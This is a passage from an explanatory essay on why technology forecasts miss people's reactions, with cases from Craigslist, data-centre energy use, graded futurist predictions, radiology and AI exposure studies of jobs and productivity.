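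Websites that ranked offers, published reviews and handled payment solved the problem of trust. They then grew by positive feedback, as more sellers attracted more buyers, who in turn attracted more sellers. A few platforms ended up with much of the trade and could charge sellers for access to it. Cairncross had used Amazon, then in a modest office in Seattle, as an example of how easily a newcomer could enter a market. In his letter to shareholders for 2018, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, reported that independent sellers' share of the merchandise sold on Amazon had risen from 3 per cent in 1999 to 58 per cent. These sellers do reach customers all over the world, but through Amazon rather than directly.

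Craigslist, a website for local classified ads, came closer to what Gates described. Most ads are free, and buyers and sellers arrange sales themselves. The first-order forecast is that advertisers save money and newspapers lose a source of income. It leaves out newspaper readers, who had been paying less because advertisers covered part of the cost.

An extra reader brings a publisher both the cover price and more advertising income, because advertisers pay more to reach a larger audience. The publisher therefore keeps the price low to attract readers, but has less reason to do so when advertising income per reader falls. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a publisher that loses 20 cents of advertising per copy makes the most profit by charging readers 10 cents more and absorbing the other 10 cents.

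Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu tested this in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (2014). Craigslist reached American cities at different times, so they could compare newspapers before and after it arrived. They also compared papers that relied heavily on classified advertising with papers that did not. After Craigslist's arrival, the heavily reliant papers cut their classified rates by about a fifth relative to the others. They raised subscription prices by about 3 per cent and lost about 4 per cent of their circulation. With fewer readers to offer, they also had to charge about 3 per cent less for display advertisements, which Craigslist did not sell.

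The affected newspapers' content also became more distinct, perhaps because each was trying to keep readers who would pay more for it. They also became less likely to put their articles online. Seamans and Zhu estimate that advertisers saved $5 billion between 2000 and 2007, so the forecast of cheaper selling was right, but people who had never placed an advertisement paid for some of that saving through higher newspaper prices. Their comparison probably understates the internet's total effect on the press, because free news and specialist job sites also hurt papers that relied little on classified advertising.

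### Half of America's electricity

Forecasters who predicted fewer commutes and fewer middlemen underestimated how people would react, but Peter Huber and Mark Mills expected a very large reaction. In their May 1999 Forbes article, *Dig More Coal, the PCs Are Coming*, they argued that every online purchase uses power in homes, networks and server rooms, and that people would go online far more. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within a decade.

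"Dig More Coal—the PCs Are Coming", a 1999 Forbes article, correctly predicted that computing would grow enormously, but it overestimated how much electricity the internet already used. It estimated the internet's share at about 8 per cent of American electricity. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the assumptions, such as how much power an ordinary computer draws, and concluded that the estimate was about eight times too large.

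The growth forecast failed instead because computing became much more energy-efficient. This is clearest in data centres, the buildings full of servers that run websites and store files. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates*, added up the equipment in use worldwide and the power it needed. They found that between 2010 and 2018 the amount of computing rose by about 550 per cent, but energy use rose by only 6 per cent. In 2018 data centres used about 1 per cent of the world's electricity. Home computers and networks would add to that figure, but would not bring it near half.

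Each unit of computing needed 84 per cent less energy in 2018 than in 2010 (1.06 ÷ 6.5 = 0.16). Servers had become more efficient, and software let one machine do work that had needed several. Companies also moved their computing from small server rooms to very large data centres, which use much less of their energy for cooling. Electricity is a major cost for operators and the bill grows with demand, so rising use encouraged some of the energy savings that offset it.

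As with coal in Jevons's Britain, some of the growth would have happened anyway, here because of smartphones, online video and cheaper chips. The rebound was therefore probably smaller than the near-perfect balance suggests, which is about 100 per cent.

Forecasting such a balance is hard because small errors compound. Energy per unit of computing fell by about 20 per cent a year. If it had fallen by 15 per cent a year, with the same growth in computing, total energy use would have risen by 77 per cent over those eight years. At 10 per cent a year, it would have nearly tripled. A forecaster in 2010 who predicted the growth in computing exactly could still have been badly wrong about electricity. Extrapolating the flat total would also have been risky, because companies can't repeat the savings from closing wasteful server rooms, and the AI boom has since pushed data-centre energy use up again.

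## Are forecasts that model reactions more accurate?

The 1993 government projection that telecommuting would barely reduce traffic proved fairly accurate, and it allowed for other drivers filling the freed road space. Huber and Mills also expected a strong reaction, but their forecast of the internet's electricity use was far too high. Anyone can pick cases like these afterwards to support either side. A fairer test is to take a whole set of forecasts, including forgotten ones, and count how many came true. Several researchers have done this, though none of them set out to test whether modelling reactions helps.

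### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight judges with scientific and industrial experience independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), where 2 meant a good prediction that had come true and 3 meant "not yet". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent met this standard.

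The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and nuclear explosives for mining. When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than 50 per cent. He recommends looking for lasting trends in cost and capability. Falling costs let more people experiment with a technology, and their work lowers costs further, an example of the positive feedback described earlier.

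Some of the failures had little to do with how people behave. Human hibernation, for example, remained medically impossible. But the economist John Kay, reviewing the same forecasts, points out that automated grocery and department stores are feasible and "we don't want them". Kahn and Wiener could have caught that error by thinking about shoppers. However, the judges graded whether each innovation had arrived, not how it affected society, so we can learn little about reactions from most of the list.

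Muehlhauser adds that 45 per cent is hard to interpret, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same innovations. Vague wording also made the judges disagree, for instance about "new techniques for keeping physically fit". He is more certain that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Their second list, of "less likely" innovations, gave odds that imply probabilities of 17 to 83 per cent, so they presumably put everything on the main list above 83 per cent. Untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of an answer tend to be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, which is much better than 45 per cent.

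### Three science fiction writers

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a larger exercise, in which Holden Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their fiction rather than for being right. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and extracted every prediction about technology it could find. Graders marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and guessed how far it had departed from conventional wisdom at the time.

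Among predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov got 44 per cent right, Clarke 47 and Heinlein 32. These rates leave out the ambiguous cases. Counting those as misses would lower the combined rate from 44 to 37 per cent. Arb also separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives totals for the first group, and subtracting them from the overall figures gives the second:

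| Writer | Technology alone | Technology with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 right (51%) | 44 of 110 right (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 right (41%) | 5 of 26 right (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 right (51%) | 61 of 173 right (35%) |

All three writers were less accurate when their predictions involved people. We would expect this if they neglected reactions, but it would also happen if social predictions were harder to make or to grade. Arb did not record which predictions allowed for a reaction. Clarke made 71 per cent of the predictions, and he had the smallest gap in accuracy between social predictions and the rest.

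The grading may also have been too lenient on first-order thinking. In 1964 Clarke predicted that by about 2000 a man could conduct his business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Arb marked this correct, and Karnofsky assumes that it refers to a business call. The prediction is right about what the technology allows but mostly wrong as a forecast of where people would work, since the households that left city centres after 2020 mostly went to the suburbs.

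This evidence has other weaknesses. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. The graders judged difficulty with hindsight, and Karnofsky disagreed with some of their scores. Those scores matter a lot, because Heinlein got credit for predicting that there would be no time travel but was right about only 1 of his 17 difficult predictions. Karnofsky still thinks the overall record is respectable for casual guesses. He agrees that past forecasters were too confident, but he doesn't think this means they had nothing useful to say, since a bold prediction with a 40 or 50 per cent chance of coming true is worth knowing about.

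### Does the method matter?

In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu tried to connect accuracy with method. He graded the predictions of well-known futurists listed on Wikipedia, generously giving credit even when a prediction came true for a different reason than the futurist gave. Ray Kurzweil scored 7 per cent, Michio Kaku 3 per cent and Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Most of the others' predictions were too vague or too far in the future to grade. Luu then added people he remembered as good forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 on predictions from 2004. Luu could not score 1990s memos by Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft because they had no clear dates, but he found their picture of the future uncannily accurate.

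Luu admits that choosing the successful group from memory is a serious flaw. We can't use a group chosen this way to estimate how often people who reason like Gates are wrong. Steve Ballmer, who worked at the same company as Gates, said the iPhone had "no chance" of gaining significant market share.

Hit rates also depend on who grades the predictions and on what the questions are. Luu gave Kurzweil 7 per cent on the same list of predictions that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had graded at 86 per cent. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against unlikely claims. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that ECRI, a medical research institute, graded its own early predictions about medical technologies, a field it knew well, and found 75 per cent still sound once the technologies were in routine use. These percentages can't be used to rank the forecasting methods,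 because the forecasters answered different questions.

Luu's examples are more useful than his percentages. Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, although he also expected mobile phones to spread. Kurzweil expected better technology to make online shopping more pleasant, but overlooked that companies might offer the same experience for less money. Microsoft's executives, by contrast, foresaw that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system unless they prevented it. Their forecast included their own company's reaction, and they were right that this reaction might not be enough.

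Luu thinks the good forecasters did better because they knew their subject in detail, while the poor ones applied one or two big ideas to everything. That may be why the Microsoft memos handled reactions well, since someone who knows an industry also knows how its customers and competitors behave. If so, telling outsiders to think about reactions might not improve their forecasts much.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reached a similar conclusion about big ideas. According to Slate Star Codex, his first large study found that most experts' predictions were about as accurate as random guesses. A small group he called foxes did a little better, named after the fable in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Luu quotes Tetlock's finding that accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Tetlock's questions were mainly political and economic, and Luu thinks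 it may be easier to judge whether a technological trend will continue.

Equilibrium reasoning can also become the one big idea that a hedgehog applies to every case. A forecaster who always says that extra demand will cancel out the saving will be roughly right about new motorways but wrong about household appliances, where the rebound is usually small.

### What worked for the telephone

The best support for including reactions in forecasts comes from a study of one technology. In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool compared forecasts about the telephone with what happened, and asked which methods had worked. He credited forecasters who combined technical analysis with market analysis. They asked what the telephone could do, what customers would pay for, and whether a company could supply it at a profit. This is part of equilibrium reasoning,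 because customers and suppliers both respond to the price.

Pool's two tests don't cover everything. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* describes a telephone newspaper that Theodore Puskas started in Hungary in 1893. More than 6,000 people subscribed to hear news, stock prices, lectures and concerts. The equipment worked and customers paid, so the idea would have passed both tests, but radio later made it obsolete.

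Selection is a problem here too. Some of the people who forecast the telephone's success also ran telephone companies. Theodore Vail left a promising career at the US Post Office for the telephone business, against the advice of a senior colleague who called the invention a "damned old Yankee notion". He later became AT&T's most important executive. Someone in that position can help make a forecast come true, and historians are less likely to study the plans of companies that failed.

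Pool warned that explaining the past is almost as hard as predicting the future. For example, to grade a forecast that the telephone would spread cities out, we would need to know how cities would have grown without it. Judges may never agree on how the telephone affected cities, though they can agree fairly easily on whether satellites broadcast to homes.

### How errors add up

The usual objection to forecasting reactions is that every additional step is another chance to be wrong. Consequences in the outer rings of a futures wheel are therefore less likely, and four steps that are each 70 per cent likely have only a 24 per cent chance of all happening (0.7⁴ = 0.24). Even the best available forecast can be more likely wrong than right. Etheredge (1997), in *What Next?*, recalls Pool's example of three outcomes with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Pool would predict the third but expect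 to be wrong, because it has a 60 per cent chance of not happening.

The multiplication is only valid if the outcome needs every link. Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that critics of new technologies often forget this when they find a weak step in one design and conclude that nobody will reach the goal, even though engineers can try another design. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material because only one had to work. If two independent routes to an outcome each have a 24 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 42 per cent. With three routes it is 56 per cent. Gwern accepts the chain argument where every route passes through the same difficult step.

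This distinction favours equilibrium reasoning over long lists of consequences. The prediction that a new motorway will fill up doesn't depend on any particular driver. Residents can drive more, haulage firms can send more trucks, and people can move to the area, and each of these adds traffic whether or not the others happen. But if a forecaster says that driverless cars will end drink-driving, so bars will sell more alcohol, so health will get worse, the last claim depends on both earlier ones.

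A numerical model with more steps can be less accurate than a cruder one, even if every step describes something real, because errors in the estimates can compound. Suppose a forecast multiplies four estimates, such as the fall in price, the response of demand, the share of people affected and the speed of adoption. If each estimate is 20 per cent too high, the result is about twice what it should be (1.2⁴ = 2.07). If each is as likely to be too low as too high, and the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel and the typical error is closer to 44 per cent.

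### When a reaction is worth including

The economist David Henderson advises forecasters to find the first-order effects first. On Econlib (2015), he quotes a story from a book he wrote with Charley Hooper. Hooper's colleague expected the Raiders, an American football team, to beat the Dallas Cowboys because a wet artificial pitch would suit their defence. Hooper noted that Dallas had won five of its six games, while the Raiders had won three of seven and had several injured players. Dallas won 28–13. The colleague's point about the pitch was valid, but the quality of the teams mattered more.

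In Henderson's rule, "first-order" means most important, whereas in a consequence list it means direct, and the two often differ. The direct effect of a new motorway is faster traffic, but the reaction is about as large, so under Henderson's rule we would start with both. One reader of the post asked how anyone is supposed to know in advance which effects are first-order. The answer isn't in Henderson's story, but we can often find out by roughly estimating the size of each effect.

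Including a reaction makes a forecast more accurate only if the estimated reaction is closer to the truth than zero, which is what a list of first-order consequences assumes. Suppose the true rebound from a more efficient refrigerator is 15 per cent. A first-order forecast is wrong by 15 percentage points, but a model that estimates the rebound at 40 per cent is wrong by 25, so the simpler forecast is more accurate. For new roads, the evidence suggests that traffic grows roughly in proportion to road capacity, an elasticity of around 1, so even a poor estimate of 0.5 is much better than zero.

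### Two cheaper rivals

A list that ignores reactions is easy to improve on, so a model of reactions should also be compared with extending a trend or looking up what happened with similar technologies. Both methods take less work than a model, and both include reactions without anyone having to describe them. For example, past traffic figures already include the trips that people added when roads got faster. The forecasters who doubted that telecommuting would empty the roads relied on this kind of record.

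Extrapolation works well until something breaks the trend. Albright's results favour it in computing, but Kay argues that anyone extending the trends of 1966 in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles would have expected far more change than took place. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler pointed to the rising speed of travel, from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 800 by 1958 and 18,000 in orbit. Airliners today fly about as fast as they did when he wrote. Extending a trend may also fail to predict what will replace it. In 1876 Western Union was sending more than four times as many telegrams as ten years earlier, and its president turned down an offer to buy Bell's telephone patents for $100,000.

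When forecasters draw on similar technologies, the difficulty is deciding what counts as similar. If a driverless car is like an extra lane, a city should look at what happened when it widened its roads. If it is like a chauffeur, the Sacramento experiment suggests that households will travel 60 per cent more miles. If it is like a taxi, people may travel less than they would in their own car. A forecaster who can choose the comparison after deciding what to predict learns little from past cases.

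Modelling reactions explicitly should have an advantage when the new situation differs from the past in a way we can describe. A change in the law or a new kind of competitor may make people respond differently, and past trends won't show the difference until it has happened. But the model has to represent the responses correctly, and it is easy to leave one out. The model of Los Angeles described earlier left out freight and implied much less new traffic than the record of American cities suggests. Nobody has tested a model and the historical record on the same new road, but on present evidence the historical record looks like the better guide.

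Evidence from other kinds of forecasting gives the simpler methods some support. In the M-Competition, a contest between statistical methods, simple ones generally did about as well as complicated ones over short horizons. But *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) describes it as well established that the best teams of forecasters beat simple statistical rules. Those teams can use any method, so their success doesn't show that equilibrium reasoning made them more accurate.

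### A test that would settle it

No published study appears to have compared equilibrium reasoning with these rivals on the same questions about a technology's social effects. Researchers could start with existing forecasts. Arb has published its full set of predictions, and ibiblio describes a database of early internet predictions that Elon University and the Pew Center built along similar lines to Pool's study. One group of readers could mark which predictions allow for a reaction, without knowing how they turned out, and a second group could grade the outcomes without seeing those marks. This would take months rather than years, but it would have the same weakness as Luu's comparison. The writers who considered reactions may also have known more about their subjects, and that could be why they were right.

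Random assignment would deal with this problem. Researchers would choose technologies that are about to spread and, for each one, a few outcomes that someone will measure anyway, such as the miles people drive or the number of workers in a trade. They would then randomly assign each forecaster to one of four methods: listing direct effects, extending trends, reasoning from similar technologies, or modeling reactions. All forecasters would get the same information and time, and would forecast each outcome as a number with a range around it. The people measuring the outcomes would not know which method each forecaster had used.

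Before the forecasts come in, a separate panel should estimate how strong the reaction to each technology is likely to be. Equilibrium reasoning should be most accurate where the panel expects strong reactions, and no more accurate than the list where it expects weak ones. If the fourth group's forecasts were more accurate than those based on the list, but not those based on trends or similar technologies, modelling reactions explicitly would not be worth the extra work.

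The study would need many technologies, because ten forecasts about driverless cars could all be wrong for the same reason. If one method were more accurate than another for 70 per cent of technologies, the researchers would need about 50 technologies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. If it were more accurate for only 60 per cent, they would need about 200. They would also have to wait, since many reactions take years. Drivers can add a trip the week a road opens, but manufacturers took decades to start building factories that made good use of electric motors.

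## What have early forecasts of AI's effects got right and wrong?

Some forecasts about AI and jobs are now old enough to check. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. More Americans have jobs now than in 2013. Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could do, but not how many employers would use computers to do them or how customers and workers would react. Later researchers applied the same approach to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

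### How an exposure study works

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) produced the best-known estimate of jobs' exposure to language models. It used O*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 sorted the tasks into three groups. A task was directly exposed if a language model alone could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. It was indirectly exposed if this would require extra software built on the model. All other tasks were unexposed.

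Eloundou and her co-authors then added up the tasks in each occupation, counting core tasks twice. Suppose a job has three core tasks and two minor ones, so the weights add up to 8. One core task is directly exposed, and another core task and a minor one are indirectly exposed. Direct exposure is 2 ÷ 8, or 25 per cent. Counting indirect exposure in full raises this to 5 ÷ 8, or 63 per cent, and counting it at half gives 44 per cent. They mostly counted it at half. By that measure, 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent were in occupations with at least half exposed.

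| What counts as exposed | Average share of an occupation's tasks | Workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure only | 14% | 3% |
| Direct, plus half of indirect | 30% | 19% |
| Direct and indirect in full | 46% | 49% |

The last column runs from 3 to 49 per cent, depending on how much weight the extra software gets. That software is the kind of complementary investment that delayed the gains from electric motors, and the study did not predict how soon anyone would make it. The raters also mostly judged work they didn't do themselves. They and GPT-4 agreed on about 81 per cent of ratings for direct exposure, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. Most tasks were unexposed, and two raters who usually answer "no" will often agree by chance.

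### Why exposure is not a forecast of job losses

An exposed task is one that AI could speed up, whether or not the worker keeps the job. Suppose a worker spends half their time on exposed tasks and AI halves the time those tasks take. The same work needs 25 per cent less labour. Employment falls by 25 per cent only if customers buy the same amount as before. If lower prices increase sales enough, employment can rise, as it did in weaving. Eloundou and colleagues describe exposure as a proxy for potential impact that doesn't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

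Their caution did not always reach the people who used the scores. Cohere's *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026) notes that the IMF, the OECD and the European Parliament have cited the estimate, and that it appears in US Senate proposals. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) found the scores in later studies of which workers need protection and which regions are at risk, and they call the scores "signals, not forecasts". In a talk published by IT Revolution, a speaker presenting the exposure results said that being exposed is "not good or bad". The speaker compared asking for AI's long-run effect on work to asking James Watt what steam would do to the world economy when his engines were pumping water out of coal mines.

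Rating the tasks again with newer models gives results that depend on the model used. When Yin and co-authors gave the original instructions to three more recent models, average exposure differed 3.6-fold between them, according to Lund and colleagues. Northwestern's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Yin and her co-authors call the method "circular" because the technology being studied is also used to measure it. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) proposes making the models base their ratings on news, research and descriptions of workplaces. This would make the ratings easier to check, but they would still describe tasks, not employment.

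Forecasters have started to include some of the factors that earlier forecasts left out. An OpenAI study of more than 900 occupations, described in Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, includes where people remain essential, how much people already use AI, and how demand responds to lower costs. It puts 46 per cent of jobs in a group that will see less immediate change.

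### Should hospitals have stopped training radiologists?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to The New Republic, he expected AI to "do better than radiologists" within five years, or perhaps ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would read scans from his advice about training. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on hospitals, patients, insurers and the law.

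The number and pay of American radiologists have since risen. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports 38,306 radiologists in 2022, up 12 per cent since 2010. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports average pay of $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year, and 7,469 open job postings in May 2026. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that hospitals also lack technologists to run the scanners, with a shortage of 600 in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, they would not have had the 5,630 radiology residents in training in 2024, equal to about 15 per cent of the practising workforce.

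Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis, and on that he was partly right. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that commercial models can detect hundreds of diseases faster and more accurately than radiologists in benchmark tests. But accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, and most of the models she describes look for a single condition in one type of image.

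Doctors also react to the software. In a 2004 trial of an early system, specialists who saw its prompts on mammograms found barely half of the cancers, while another group reading the same films without prompts found 68 per cent. Many in the first group seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer. Benchmarks of the software alone don't measure this reaction.

About half of American radiologists now use AI in some form, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. At the Mayo Clinic, one tool saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image (The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025)). Even so, radiologist employment has not fallen.

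One explanation is that cheaper and faster scans led doctors to order more of them. This happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Within a year, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27 per cent more productive at reading X-rays and 98 per cent more productive at reading CT scans. Mousa reports that imaging per insured American rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, and that no radiologists lost their jobs. Radiology caseloads grew by another 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. AI may have contributed a little, but more Americans had health insurance and the population was ageing. *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* cites a 38.6 per cent rise in Americans aged 65 or over between 2010 and 2020. Most of this growth in caseloads would probably have happened without AI, so radiology is weak evidence that AI creates enough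 demand to replace the work it saves.

Another explanation is that, besides reading scans, radiologists supervise examinations, advise other doctors and carry out procedures. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, averages that study with one that followed a single doctor in advanced training and gets 67 per cent, but for a broader category that includes performing the scans. Software that did all the work in the narrower category would remove about a third of the job, compared with two-thirds for the broader one.

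Langlotz estimated how 15 uses of AI would affect each of a radiologist's tasks and multiplied the effects together. For example, if software clears half of all mammograms without a human and drafting reports saves 20 per cent of the time on the rest, reading time falls to 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent of its old level. Langlotz estimated that radiologists' hours would fall by 33 per cent over five years, with a range of 14 to 49 per cent. Many of the inputs were estimates from experience because nobody had measured them.

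Langlotz expects growth in imaging to more than offset the fall in hours, but he did not model that growth. Offsetting a 33 per cent saving requires 49 per cent more work (1 ÷ 0.67). If caseloads keep growing as they did from 2018 to early 2025, they will rise by only about 17 per cent in five years, and hours will fall by 21 per cent. At his lowest estimate, a 14 per cent saving, hours would stay about the same. His conclusion that job losses are unlikely therefore depends on slow adoption, faster growth in imaging, or a shortage large enough to absorb the difference. Slow adoption is plausible, and Langlotz thinks it unlikely that every hospital will use all 15 applications. But Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* reports a projection that imaging will grow by only 17 to 27 per cent in 30 years, while the supply of radiologists grows by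 nearly 26 per cent. If that projection is right and AI saves a third of the work, the shortage could become a surplus.

Regulation also protects radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The Food and Drug Administration demands much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, and developers need new approval when they retrain a model. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says the hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI.

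Liability would remain an obstacle even if regulators relaxed these rules. A faulty program can harm many patients before anyone notices, so malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed. The maker of IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, got around this by agreeing to compensate clinics for the program's errors if they use it as approved.

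British evidence suggests that law and insurance are only part of the explanation. Three-quarters of British radiology departments use AI, but it has not yet relieved the workload, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. The Royal College of Radiologists found that only 11 per cent use it to draft reports, and only 24 per cent of those say it reduces their work. No other use of AI in radiology did better. A better test would let some hospitals use AI alone for screening mammograms and compare their staffing and missed cancers with those of similar hospitals.

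Hinton's forecast may have affected the outcome too. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions. If many did, that made radiologists scarcer and helped raise their pay. But the number of residency positions rose by about a third between 2010 and 2025, so the effect on training was probably small.

### Young workers and software developers

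Gans takes the radiologists' success as a reassuring sign for other occupations, because their work seemed especially easy to automate. One of Mousa's readers objected that most other workers, such as software developers, lack the same legal protection. An employer can use AI-written code without a licensed developer's signature, so developers are a better test of what happens when rules don't slow adoption.

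The most influential evidence comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of software developers in that age group was nearly 20 per cent below its peak by July 2025. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in work that AI automates, and were not apparent where it mainly assists people.

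The timing has other possible explanations. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all employees equally. But a firm short of money usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, and this mostly affects young people. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes a widely discussed paper with similar findings on early-career workers, and reports its authors' warning that they can't definitively say AI was the cause.

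Broader studies have found less evidence of harm to workers. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025) tested for several kinds of harm, using five measures of exposure to AI, and found no clear sign of significant job losses. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* looked at how the labour market had changed since ChatGPT's launch and reached a similar conclusion, "for now". In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours.

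These results are compatible with a real loss of jobs among beginners. If 22- to 25-year-olds hold 8 per cent of the jobs in an occupation, a 13 per cent fall in their employment reduces the occupation's total employment by only about 1 per cent. Economists studying the whole occupation could easily miss it.

Lund and colleagues also describe a study by Dominski and Lee that found much larger effects. Between early 2023 and early 2025, each additional 10 points of exposure was associated with a fall of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points in employment. For two occupations 30 points apart in exposure, this implies a gap of 17 to 26 percentage points. Brookings would probably have noticed a change that large, so the estimate may include differences between occupations that have little to do with AI. The choice of exposure score also matters, because Frank and co-authors found that scores from different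 studies are only weakly correlated and sometimes point in opposite directions.

AI has directly displaced workers in some kinds of work. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on a large online platform before and after ChatGPT's release. In the most affected fields, such as copy-editing, freelancers' monthly jobs fell by about 2 per cent and their earnings by about 5 per cent relative to other freelancers. Clients could switch to AI without redesigning a company or dismissing an employee, which may be why the effect appeared within months. Snap and Block have also cited AI as a reason for cutting thousands of jobs, though a company may prefer that explanation to admitting that it hired too many people.

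The deadlines for some forecasts of job losses have not yet passed. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei has more recently argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. The evidence on young developers is consistent with the direction of his 2025 forecast, but the effect is far smaller than he predicted.

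### How much will AI add to productivity?

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used exposure scores to forecast AI's effect on the whole economy. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) relies on a result that Charles Hulten proved in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small improvement in one activity raises total productivity by

share of the economy affected × saving in cost.

The share is the activity's sales divided by GDP. Acemoglu started from the roughly 20 per cent of tasks that count as exposed to AI under Eloundou and colleagues' scores. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of these within ten years, which gives 4.6 per cent of the economy. Experiments with AI suggested an average cost saving of 14.4 per cent, so productivity would rise by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66 per cent over the decade. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across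 economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a wider range of 0.5 to 2.5 per cent from Acemoglu's work and calls it optimistic.

Hulten's theorem allows for people's reactions to a change, but shows that when the change is small enough, those reactions have almost no further effect on total output. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in 2019 that when changes are large, this first-order approximation omits changes in the share itself. These depend on how easily buyers can substitute one product for another, how industries supply each other, whether larger producers have lower costs, and how freely workers and equipment can move.

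A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose the affected activity makes up 4.6 per cent of the economy and workers can move freely. The *elasticity of substitution* is the percentage by which purchases of a product rise, relative to purchases of other products, when its relative price falls by 1 per cent.

| Fall in cost | Share × saving | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
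| 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.69% | 0.72% | 0.77% |
| 90% | 4.1% | 6.6% | 11% | 41% |

With Acemoglu's numbers, the omitted reactions hardly matter. If AI made the same tasks 90 per cent cheaper, the forecast would depend mostly on whether people wanted much more of what those tasks produce. If they didn't, the parts of the economy that AI hadn't improved would limit growth.

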